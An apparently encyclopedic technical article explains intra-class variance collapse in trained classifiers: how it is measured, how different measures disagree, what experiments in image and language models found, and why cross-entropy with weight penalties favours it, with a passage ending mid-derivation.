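# Intra-class variance collapse: how the representations of one class converge to their class mean

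## What collapses, and how it is measured

Intra-class variance collapse is a pattern that appears in neural networks trained to sort inputs into classes. Such a network computes a vector of numbers for each input. Late in training, the vectors for different examples of one class (thousands of photographs of dogs, for instance) often converge until they almost coincide with their average, the class mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported the pattern in image classifiers trained on seven standard datasets. Theorists have since studied why common training losses favour it, and experimenters have studied when real networks come close to it and how it affects performance on new data.

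### Embeddings, class means and two kinds of spread

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an input x into a vector h(x) of p numbers, called the embedding of x. Many papers call it the feature, representation or last-layer activation instead. A single linear layer then computes one score per class, w_c·h(x) + b_c, where w_c is a weight vector and b_c a constant for class c. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-18, a widely used image network, p is 512. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the number of classes C is 10.

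Suppose every class has the same number of training samples. The class mean μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average over all the classes. The deviation of any embedding h from the global mean then splits into two pieces:

h − μ_G = (h − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ_G)

Multiplying a deviation by its own transpose and averaging over the training set gives a covariance matrix, a p × p table of the variances and covariances of the coordinates. The left-hand side yields the total covariance Σ_T. The two pieces on the right yield the within-class covariance Σ_W, which describes how embeddings scatter around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B, which describes how the class means scatter around the global mean. The cross terms vanish, because the deviations from a class mean sum to zero within that class, and so

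Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B

The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of Σ_W is the average squared distance from an embedding to its class mean, and the trace of Σ_B is the average squared distance from a class mean to the global mean.

Collapse means that Σ_W goes to zero as training proceeds while Σ_B does not. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) includes the condition on Σ_B to exclude degenerate cases, such as a network whose embeddings are all zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho called the phenomenon variability collapse and labelled it NC1. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) call it "intra-class variance-collapse" in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, and other papers call it within-class variability collapse or class collapse.

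In proofs, the collapse is usually exact, with every embedding equal to its class mean. Trained networks only approach that state. The measured spread falls for a time and then levels off above zero, as Tirer and colleagues observe of published experiments generally. Calling a trained network "collapsed" therefore means that some measure of spread has become small, so the claim depends on which measure is used.

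### The larger pattern and the simplex

NC1 is the first of four regularities that Papyan and colleagues grouped under the name neural collapse. The second, NC2, is that the class means, once the global mean is subtracted, approach equal lengths and are separated by equal angles that are as wide as possible. In NC3, the linear layer's weight vector w_c comes to point in the same direction as the centred mean of class c. In NC4, the label with the highest score becomes the label of the nearest class mean. Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from exact NC1 and NC2 if the linear layer is the best one for the given embeddings, meaning that it either minimises squared error or maximises the margin between classes. NC1 can hold without NC2, because every class may shrink to a point while the points sit at unequal angles.

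The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF), which consists of C vectors of equal length with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between every pair. With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions. With three, the cosine is −1/2, or 120 degrees, as with the vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2) in the plane. The angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand.

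No equal-angled arrangement has wider angles. If C unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine a, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)a. This cannot be negative, so a cannot fall below −1/(C − 1). At that value the vectors sum to zero, so any C − 1 of them determine the last, and they all fit in C − 1 dimensions.

### Two measures that can disagree

The size of Σ_W alone is a poor measure of collapse, because embeddings change length during training. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The average embedding length fell from about 27 at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) to 1.06 at epoch 310, when the network met the study's criterion for collapse. Shrinking every embedding by that factor would reduce tr(Σ_W) more than six-hundredfold without making the classes any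 tighter relative to the distances between them. Dividing within-class spread by between-class spread removes this effect, and researchers do this in two ways.

The older measure, from Papyan and colleagues, is

tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C

Here Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B. An ordinary inverse does not exist when p is at least C, since the centred class means sum to zero and so span at most C − 1 directions. The pseudoinverse inverts Σ_B along those directions and is zero along all others. The trace is the sum, over the principal directions in which the class means differ, of the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance. Papyan and colleagues treat Σ_W as noise and Σ_B as signal, and justify the scaling by saying that it puts the noise into a "common frame of reference across epochs". *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (Tirer and Bruna, 2022)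 relates the measure to Fisher's ratio, a classical statistic for how well groups separate. In experiments in *Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026), the measure was 21.3 for untrained networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.034 for the same networks late in training.

The second measure compares total amounts of spread and disregards direction:

tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B)

Tirer and colleagues proposed this ratio because it is easier to handle in proofs, and they point out that the trace of a covariance matrix is zero only if the matrix is zero. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) attributes the ratio to them and lists several later papers that adopted it. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran had used an algebraically identical quantity earlier in 2022.

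The two measures can give different results even for four points in the plane. Suppose class A consists of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and class B of (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the global mean is the origin. Every embedding lies 0.5 above or below its class mean, so the only non-zero entry of Σ_W is 0.25, for the vertical direction. The class means differ only horizontally, so the only non-zero entry of Σ_B is 1, for the horizontal direction, and Σ_B⁺ = Σ_B. The product Σ_W Σ_B⁺ is therefore zero. This makes the first measure zero, which would indicate complete collapse, but the second measure is 0.25/1 = 0.25.

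The discrepancy comes from the pseudoinverse, which discards all spread at right angles to the differences between class means. If the spread instead lies along the line between the two means, with class A at (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) and class B at (−1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), the second measure is still 0.25, but the first rises from 0 to 0.125. Dividing every coordinate by ten changes neither measure in either arrangement.

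There is a reason to leave out the vertical spread. In the original example, a linear layer that uses only the first coordinate gives identical scores to both members of each class, so the vertical difference has no effect on telling A from B. But it is still variation within a class, and another task might depend on it.

Real networks have the same kind of hidden spread. In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They split the within-class spread into two portions. The portion along the directions in which class means differ fell steadily, while the portion at right angles to those directions kept growing. Both the pseudoinverse measure and the trace ratio still declined in that network. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, however, the pseudoinverse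 measure fell under all three training schedules, while the trace ratio showed no consistent trend. This is unsurprising because ten class means span at most nine of the 512 directions, and spread in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 503, counts towards the trace ratio but not the pseudoinverse measure.

The pseudoinverse also has a numerical weakness. Rounding errors turn the zero eigenvalues of Σ_B into tiny positive ones, so software has to treat eigenvalues below some cut-off as zero. Genuine eigenvalues can also be small enough to cause trouble. The 999th in the ImageNet network was about 0.002, so the inversion multiplies any within-class variance along that direction by about 500. Xu and Liu proposed a replacement, the Variability Collapse Index, equal to 1 − tr(Σ_T⁺ Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B), which inverts the better-conditioned total covariance. Unlike the other two measures,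 it does not change when an invertible linear map stretches or shears the embeddings. For the four points above it is 0, like the pseudoinverse measure, so it also misses the vertical spread. Of the three, only the trace ratio is zero exactly when every embedding sits on its class mean.

### The losses that training minimises

A loss is the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the network's weights. For classifiers the standard choice is cross-entropy. It converts the C scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, and the loss on a sample of class y is then

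−log( exp(w_y·h + b_y) / [exp(w_1·h + b_1) + … + exp(w_C·h + b_C)] )

that is, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. The cost never reaches zero, however confident the prediction, so training can go on changing the embeddings after the network already labels every training sample correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho call this late period the terminal phase of training, and it is where they observed collapse.

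Contrastive losses need no linear layer and compare embeddings directly with one another. Each term involves an anchor with embedding z, a positive sample z⁺ that ought to lie near it, and k negative samples z₁⁻, …, z_k⁻ that ought to lie further off. The version that Nguyen and colleagues use in their experiments, a form of the popular InfoNCE loss, is

log( 1 + (1/k) · [exp(z·(z₁⁻ − z⁺)) + … + exp(z·(z_k⁻ − z⁺))] )

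Each exponent is the anchor's similarity (inner product) to one negative minus its similarity to the positive. The loss therefore falls when the positive moves towards the anchor or a negative moves away. If all embeddings have length 1, every exponent lies between −2 and 2, and the loss lies between about 0.13 and 2.13.

Class labels do not appear in this formula and can only affect which samples are chosen. Without labels, the positive is usually an altered copy of the anchor, such as the same photograph cropped differently or with shifted colours. This article calls it an augmented-copy positive. With labels, the positive can be a separate sample from the anchor's class, which this article calls a same-class positive.

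Negatives also come in two kinds. Other-class negatives come only from classes other than the anchor's, so choosing them requires labels. Whole-dataset negatives come from all the data, so they will sometimes share the anchor's class, which is called class collision. With ten equally common classes and 256 negatives, about 26 negatives on average belong to the anchor's class, and the loss pushes their embeddings away from the anchor's, whereas collapse would bring them together.

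Training usually includes weight decay as well, a pressure towards small weights. One common form adds a penalty to the loss, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength. The gradient of the penalty is λW, so a step with learning rate η becomes

W_new = W − η(gradient + λW)

This is coupled weight decay. The decoupled kind shrinks the weights directly, outside the gradient:

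W_new = (1 − ηλ)W − η · gradient

For plain gradient descent, coupled and decoupled weight decay are the same formula with the terms in a different order. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, stress that this equivalence does not extend to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each component of the gradient by its recent size. Coupled decay is rescaled along with the rest of the gradient, while decoupled decay, as in AdamW, is not.

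### Embeddings as free variables

The embeddings of a real network depend on millions of shared weights through many nonlinear layers, and few exact statements about them are within reach. Most proofs about collapse therefore use a simplification, the unconstrained features model. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced it under that name; a closely related version is the layer-peeled model. It discards the encoder and treats the embedding of each training sample as a vector that the optimiser can place anywhere. For a classifier the problem becomes one of choosing W, b and all the embeddings h_i so as to minimise

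average loss(W h_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²

where y_i is the label of sample i and H is the matrix whose columns are the embeddings. Some limit on size, through penalties like these or a cap on length, is necessary with cross-entropy. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, notes that once every training sample has the right label, multiplying all the scores by an ever larger factor drives the loss towards zero, so that without a limit there is no best solution to describe. For the contrastive case Nguyen and colleagues cap the length of every embedding at 1.

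The argument for the model is that modern networks have enough parameters to approximate any continuous function, so they can put the training embeddings more or less wherever the loss is lowest. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) supports this with an experiment in which large networks trained on randomly assigned labels still showed neural collapse. Random labels are unrelated to the content of the images, so at least in that experiment, similarity among the inputs of a class cannot have made their embeddings converge.

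The simplified model contains embeddings only for the training samples, and Mixon, Parshall and Pi concede that it "has no hope of generalizing to a test set". Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, point out that they apply weight decay to W and to the embeddings, whereas in practice it is applied to all the network's weights and not directly to the embeddings. Tirer and colleagues add that the deep layers of a real network cannot arbitrarily rearrange the outputs of earlier layers. A theorem in this model identifies the arrangement of embeddings with the lowest loss, but whether a given network reaches that arrangement has to be tested empirically.

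### Collapse of everything to one point

In machine learning, "collapse" also commonly refers to a failure in which a network maps all inputs, whatever their class, to the same or nearly the same embedding. If the embeddings are identical, Σ_W and Σ_B are both zero and the embeddings carry no information about the inputs. In intra-class variance collapse, the class means stay apart, so the class of every training sample can still be identified from its embedding. Minority collapse, in which the means of several small classes merge while larger classes keep separate means, is an intermediate case.

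Total collapse is a particular danger for training methods without labels or negatives, because a loss that depends only on the closeness of positive pairs is at its minimum when every input has the same embedding. With negatives, this solution no longer minimizes the loss. If all embeddings coincide, every exponent in the contrastive loss above is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If two classes instead gather at opposite unit vectors and the negatives come from the other class, the loss is about 0.13. Cross-entropy also rules out total collapse, because identical embeddings give every input the same predicted probabilities. With ten equally common classes, the average loss then cannot fall below log 10, about 2.3.

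A classifier's embeddings can all shrink to zero when training goes wrong. When Rupa trained the five-layer digit network with optimiser settings meant for a residual network, the average embedding length went to zero, and the study excluded the run as degenerate. A low tr(Σ_W) in that run would have looked like success. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance offers some protection because its denominator also goes to zero, leaving 0/0 in the limit, but the ratio is easier to trust when reported with the size of Σ_B.

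## Measurements in trained classifiers

### The experiments of 2020

Papyan and colleagues looked for collapse in standard image classifiers trained in the usual way. Their seven datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes), STL-10 and ImageNet. They trained three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on each dataset, choosing the depth to suit it. Every class in a dataset had the same number of training images, and for ImageNet they used 600 per class, roughly half of the full set. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering training images.

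The group trained the networks with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. They tried 10 learning rates for each ImageNet network and 25 for each of the others. For each pairing of dataset and architecture, they kept the model with the lowest test error at the end of training, so the published curves describe 21 of the 480 trained models.

Strictly, the terminal phase of training begins at 100% training accuracy. Some of these datasets contain mislabelled images that can prevent a perfect score, so the group set the start at 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet. The within-class measure tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C was already falling before that point and kept falling well after it. On CIFAR-10, at most 50 of the 50,000 training images were still misclassified when the terminal phase began, so the later contraction must come mainly from lowering the loss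 on images the network already classified correctly.

### How far the measure falls

Papyan and colleagues plotted the measure on a logarithmic axis. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read the values for one of the three architectures as about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST and above 1 on ImageNet. "Collapse" on ImageNet thus meant that the measure declined but stayed well above zero.

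With many classes, a network can have a value above 1 and still reach a training accuracy above 99%. Suppose the class means form a simplex ETF and the embeddings scatter around them with the same standard deviation σ in each of the C − 1 directions in which the means differ. If the measure equals m, any two class means are σ√(2(C − 1)/m) apart. For m = 1 and ten classes, the midpoint between two means is only 2.1 standard deviations from each, so some embeddings will fall on the wrong side. For a thousand classes, it is 22 standard deviations away, and practically none will. In both cases, the total scatter around the class means is about as large as the scatter of the means around the global mean. A network can therefore separate a thousand classes almost perfectly without the embeddings of any class converging close to a point.

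Zhu and colleagues also compared MNIST and ImageNet by a simpler ratio, the spread of a class divided by the length of its mean. The ratio averaged 0.00075 in a ResNet-18 they trained on MNIST and about 0.33 on ImageNet, a figure they took from Cui and colleagues (2024). Because the length of the mean is measured from the origin, an offset shared by all classes would make the ratio smaller without tightening any class. The ImageNet average also hides differences between classes, since those the network classifies poorly tend to scatter more widely.

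Measurements by Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto complicate the idea that representations collapse less on harder datasets. They trained plain fully connected networks with six hidden layers for 300 epochs, using squared-error loss. The table gives tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C at the last hidden layer, averaged over ten random starts.

| Dataset | Training images per class | Before training | Terminal phase |
|---|---|---|---|
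| MNIST | 5,000 | 1.25 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6,000 | 2.85 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 21.3 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 48.1 | 0.0013 |

Before training, the datasets rank as their difficulty would suggest. Afterwards CIFAR-100, arguably the hardest of the four, has the lowest value, possibly because it has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10 and the network therefore has fewer points to bring together. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto did not vary the sample size to test this. The final value for MNIST is about forty times higher than in the 2020 experiments. The final value evidently depends on the network, the loss and the training schedule as well as the data, so a value for one dataset means little without those details.

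### Depth, layers and activation functions

In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) measured collapse in ResNets and in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to relate them to one another. In both architectures, collapse was stronger in networks with more layers.

Within a single network, the contraction happens in the late layers. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) computed the trace ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) at every layer of fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets after every epoch, using a small class-balanced sample of the training data. In early layers the ratio tended to rise above its value after the first epoch, while in late layers it fell. The boundary between the two groups of layers appeared early in training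 and did not move afterwards. Sciandra and colleagues then replaced the contracting layers with a simple classifier in mid-training and reached accuracy comparable to that of the full network. A low ratio at the last layer is therefore not evidence that the layers before it have discarded the differences within a class.

The nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input also affects how far the variance collapses. In Rupa's experiments, the trace ratio fell below 0.01 in five-layer networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. It levelled off between 0.03 and 0.08 in networks with the smoother functions tanh and GELU, and in networks with three hidden layers or fewer. Rupa therefore used different thresholds for collapse within the same study, below 0.01 for the ReLU networks and below 0.05 for the others.

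### What a finite run can show

Under NC1, the within-class spread should fall below any positive threshold if training continues long enough. No experiment can observe this limit directly. For example, if one network's measure after t epochs is 1/t and another's is 1/t + 0.0005, their values at epoch 350 are 0.0029 and 0.0034. Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide that gap, yet only the first measure tends to zero. A falling curve is good evidence that the spread is decreasing and of how low it is by a given epoch, but it cannot rule out that the spread will level off at a small positive value.

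A curve that has stopped falling is also ambiguous. When Rupa trained with cross-entropy alone, the trace ratio stayed above 0.076 for all 600 epochs, although training accuracy had been 100% since epoch 10. The runs that did collapse switched from cross-entropy to squared error after 200 epochs. The 600-epoch run may not be evidence against collapse under cross-entropy, because its schedule gradually reduced the learning rate, and embeddings stop moving wherever they are when the steps become very small. Cross-entropy also slows training because its gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability given to that class. At p = 0.999, the gradient's magnitude is a thousandth of its maximum. The optimiser also makes a difference, as Zhao and colleagues found. Rupa's run does show that perfect training accuracy and several hundred further epochs do not guarantee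 a low ratio.

Some of the disagreement comes from reading "collapse" literally. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) takes neural collapse to mean that each class shrinks to a single prototype point, which would make the shape of the variation within a class irrelevant. It concludes that observations of deep networks and of the inferior temporal cortex (a visual area of the brain) do not support such a collapse. The ImageNet values support that objection, but they are also consistent with the finding that within-class spread declines relative to the distances between classes.

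### Augmentation and wrong labels

Most practical training differs from the 2020 experiments in ways that keep within-class variability higher. Engineers often stop training when performance on held-out data no longer improves, which may be long before the measure levels off. They also use augmentation, which Zhu and colleagues count among the main obstacles to full collapse, and which Rupa left out of the CIFAR-10 runs because it inflates within-class variability. Without augmentation, the network only has to map a fixed set of images from each class to the same point, whereas random crops and flips produce new versions of each image in every epoch. A crop may even remove the object that the label names.

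Wrong labels have an effect that is easy to calculate in a simple case. Take two equally common classes, and suppose the network sends every image to +1 or −1 according to what the image really shows. If a fraction ε of the labels in each class is wrong, the images labelled as the first class have a mean of 1 − 2ε and a variance of 4ε(1 − ε). The trace ratio is then

4ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)²

With 1% of labels wrong, this comes to 0.041, four times Rupa's stricter threshold, even though the network has sorted the images perfectly by content.

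The network can get below this floor by memorising the errors, moving each mislabelled image to the mean of the class on its label. The experiments with random labels described earlier show that large networks can do this. Memorisation may still leave more variance within each class than clean labels would. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) cites research in which memorising noisy labels probably weakened collapse.

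When the same input occurs with different labels, no network can reach exact collapse with separate class means, even by memorising the data or training for longer. The network computes a single embedding for that input, and this embedding belongs to both classes. If both classes had collapsed, the embedding would equal both class means, so the means would coincide.

### Language models

In text, the same passage can often be followed by different words. A language model computes an embedding of a passage and uses a linear layer to score every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training it with cross-entropy is classification, with the next token as the label. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. More than half of the sequences open with "Once upon a time", and a comma comes next in only three-quarters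 of those. The embedding of that opening therefore belongs to the comma's class and to at least one other.

Other conditions were also unfavourable to collapse. The 29,233 classes were very unequal in size, the embeddings had at most 1,024 dimensions, and no model trained for more than ten epochs. A simplex ETF needs at least C − 1 dimensions, so it was impossible with this many classes, but the number of classes would not by itself stop each class's embeddings from shrinking to a point.

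Wu and Papyan found that normalised within-class variance fell as model size and training time increased, but never reached zero. The decline is hard to interpret because their measure depends on the length of the embeddings. For each pair of classes, it divides the average within-class variance by the fourth power of the distance between the two class means. Doubling the length of every embedding multiplies the variance by 4 and the denominator by 16, so the measure drops to a quarter although the classes are no tighter relative to their separation. Wu and Papyan also report that the class means grew longer with model width and training, so some of the decline may reflect length alone.

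Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, attributes a spurious hundredfold trend in an earlier version of the paper to this kind of measure, and instead uses shares of the total variance, which do not depend on length. Abrahao measured 14 published models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance lay among embeddings with the same next token. The exception, GPT-2 XL, had 69% and an abnormal arrangement of class means. The shares for the 13 models showed no consistent trend with model size. They correspond to trace ratios between about 3.7 and 10.6, hundreds of times the level that Rupa required of an image classifier.

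Collapse concerns training data, but not all of these models were trained on Wikipedia text. Abrahao's second test partly addresses this problem. On a sample of the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, the share was 83% to 87% in the models tested.

The within-token share also changes differently during training than in image classifiers. In Pythia it fell to between 66% and 68% in the first few hundred steps and later rose above 83%, while the model's predictions kept improving. In OLMo-2, a model from another family, it fell from 99% before training to 73%, then rose to 80%.

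One reason for this spread to persist is that cross-entropy on ambiguous text is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose only two tokens, a and b, are possible, and a follows one context 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Both contexts then contribute embeddings to the class of a. To give the right probabilities, the score of a minus the score of b must be log 9 in the first context and −log 9 in the second. If the weight vectors of a and b are at most R apart, the two embeddings must be at least 2 log 9/R, or about 4.4/R, apart.

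Abrahao proves a more general inequality for a pair of tokens. Let D be the average squared distance of the pair's embeddings from their joint mean, q the average probability the model gives to the first token when choosing between the two, and I the amount of information that the context carries about this choice, as the model uses it. Then

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I/R²

D pools the embeddings of both tokens, so two perfectly tight clusters some distance apart could satisfy the inequality. Despite the paper's title, the inequality therefore does not rule out the collapse of a single token's class. The bound is also loose. Abrahao tested the variance of the difference between the two tokens' scores, which is the quantity the proof controls most directly. This variance exceeded its floor in all 286 pairs, with a median of 21 times the floor. The information in the context can account for some of the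 spread, but the inequality leaves most of it unexplained.

The example of "Once upon a time" makes the role of ambiguity in this spread seem clearer than it is. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that long contexts almost never repeat exactly, so most occur in training with only one next token. A model with enough capacity and training time could in principle memorise these contexts and collapse. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on artificial languages in which every context has exactly one correct continuation. One language had 800 inputs in eight classes, and each class was a combination of a colour and a shape. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar embeddings even if their labels differed. Over as many as 10,000 epochs, this similarity faded, within-class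 variability fell, and the larger models moved towards the simplex arrangement.

The transformer architecture therefore does not prevent collapse. But the experiment with colours and shapes removed several obstacles at once, because the labels were unambiguous, there were only eight classes, and the models saw every example thousands of times. Large language models usually make only a few passes over their training text, so they may keep their within-class spread partly because they see each example too few times to memorise it. Training on a small body of natural text for thousands of epochs would help to separate the effect of few passes from that of ambiguous labels.

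## Why cross-entropy pulls a class to one point

The cross-entropy loss on a sample depends only on its embedding, its label and the linear layer. Samples of a class share the label and the linear layer, so their loss is the same function of the embedding. If embeddings can move freely and this function, together with some limit on their size, has a single best position, that position is best for every sample of the class. Cross-entropy therefore favours collapse even though it has no term that compares two embeddings.

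### The push on a single embedding

Let q be the vector of the C probabilities that the model gives for a sample of class y, and let e_y be the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is q − e_y, a standard result that *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives in a few lines. Since the scores are Wh + b, the gradient with respect to the embedding h is

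Wᵀ(q − e_y)

Gradient descent moves the embedding the opposite way, in the direction

(1 − q_y) w_y − Σ_{c≠y} q_c w_c

The embedding therefore moves towards the weight vector of its own class and away from the weight vectors of other classes, especially classes to which the model wrongly gives a high probability. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) calls these two effects "pull" and "push", and attributes neural collapse on balanced data to their combination. Both weaken as the prediction improves, because the pull has coefficient 1 − q_y and the push coefficients sum to the same value.

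Cross-entropy pulls each embedding towards a weight vector rather than the class mean, so some gaps within a class can remain. In the earlier example of four points in the plane, class A is at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and class B is at (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). If the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both members of A have scores of 1 and −1, which give the correct class a probability of 0.88. Descent moves both in the direction (0.24, 0), so the vertical gap between them does not change. If the members of A are at (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) instead, the directions are (0.09, 0) and (0.54, 0). The embedding at (0.5, 0) moves faster, so the gap narrows.

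### The averaging argument

A short argument covers both kinds of gap. Hold the linear layer fixed and treat the loss on a sample of class y as a function of its embedding:

ℓ_y(h) = log( Σ_c exp(w_c·h + b_c) ) − (w_y·h + b_y)

This function is convex, which means that along any straight line its graph bends upwards or stays straight. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, prove it from the second derivative. If the C scores change at rates a_1, …, a_C along the line, the second derivative is

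Σ_c q_c a_c² − (Σ_c q_c a_c)²

This is the variance of the numbers a_c when a_c has probability q_c, and a variance is never negative. It is zero only if all the a_c are equal. In that case every score rises by the same amount and the probabilities do not change.

For a convex function, the average of its values at several points is at least its value at the average point (Jensen's inequality). Applied to the n_y embeddings of class y, this gives

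(1/n_y) Σ_i ℓ_y(h_i) ≥ ℓ_y(μ_y)

so moving every embedding of the class to the class mean cannot raise the average loss. The squared-norm penalty obeys an exact identity:

(1/n_y) Σ_i ‖h_i‖² = ‖μ_y‖² + (1/n_y) Σ_i ‖h_i − μ_y‖²

The same move, replacing each embedding with its class mean, also removes the last term. This lowers the penalty by λ_H/2 times the total squared distance of the embeddings from their class mean, which is a strict decrease unless the embeddings were already equal. The penalties on W and b do not change because W and b stay fixed. Any solution with spread inside a class can therefore be improved, so every global minimiser of the penalised problem has each class at a single point.

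In the example with a vertical gap, averaging leaves the loss at 0.127 and lowers the mean squared length of the embeddings from 1.25 to 1. In the example with a horizontal gap, averaging lowers the mean squared length by the same amount and also reduces the average loss from 0.181 to 0.127.

The argument applies to one class at a time, so it holds however many samples the other classes have. Hong and Ling (2023) prove the result for arbitrary class sizes in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, using an equivalent convex problem in the scores. Unequal class sizes change where the class means lie, but each class still shrinks to a point.

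Convexity is needed only to show that averaging does not raise the loss. That step would also hold for any other loss that is convex in the scores, such as squared error.

The penalty is needed to remove spread that doesn't affect the scores. E and Wojtowytsch point out that convexity alone brings together only the outputs of a class, and only up to a constant added to all of a sample's scores. With 512-dimensional embeddings and ten classes, the embeddings that produce a given set of scores form a flat space of at least 502 dimensions, and they all have the same cross-entropy. A squared-norm penalty selects the shortest embedding in that space.

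Cross-entropy can pull a class to one point only if the embeddings are free to move independently. A toy encoder h = ax, with one adjustable number a, can give the inputs x = 1 and x = 2 the same embedding only by setting a = 0, which sends every input to zero. E and Wojtowytsch also construct shallow networks whose outputs within a class stay unequal under gradient descent, even though the classes are perfectly separable.

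The argument has one further limit, which is that it does not keep the classes apart. If the penalties are too strong, the global minimiser puts every embedding at zero. For N training samples in C equal classes, and at least C embedding dimensions, Hong and Ling show that this happens exactly when

√(λ_W λ_H) ≥ 1/√(NC)

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images in ten classes, the threshold is about 0.0014. Below it the classes separate, and the correct score exceeds each of the others by

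log( √C / (√N · √(λ_W λ_H)) − C + 1 )

If both penalty strengths are 0.0001, this margin is 4.9 and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.94. A weaker penalty raises that probability.

### The lowest possible loss

Averaging shows that each class occupies a point but leaves open where the points are. For balanced classes, Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, answer this with an explicit lower bound. They omit the constants b_c and replace the penalty on the embeddings with a cap, so that no embedding is longer than ρ. The average cross-entropy loss is then at least

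log( 1 + (C − 1) exp( −ρ ‖W‖ √C/(C − 1) ) )

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The loss equals this bound if and only if three conditions hold:

- all embeddings of a class are equal;
- the C resulting points form a simplex ETF centred on the origin, at distance ρ from it;
- each weight vector is a positive multiple of the point of its class, with the same multiple for every class.

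These are exact versions of NC1, NC2 and NC3. For ten classes, embeddings of length 1 and weight vectors of length 5, the lowest possible loss is log(1 + 9 exp(−50/9)), or about 0.034. The correct class then has a score of 5 and every other class has a score of −5/9, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.966. If the ten points were at right angles to one another and each weight vector still pointed at its class's point, the other scores would be 0 and the loss would be 0.059.

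A cap discourages hidden spread differently from a penalty, because any length an embedding has in directions absent from W leaves less for its margin. Suppose each embedding in the example has a component of 0.1 in such directions, and these components average to zero within each class. The part that affects the scores shrinks to 0.995, and the loss rises only from 0.0342 to 0.0352, while the trace ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) is 0.01. A network can therefore have a loss close to the minimum and still have measurable variation within its classes. Graf and colleagues caution that their theorem covers only exact minimisers.

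The simplex comes from two further uses of Jensen's inequality, which Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, set out for the case of one unit vector u_i per class. Let the weight vector of class i be αu_i. The loss on class i is

log( 1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(α(u_j·u_i − 1)) )

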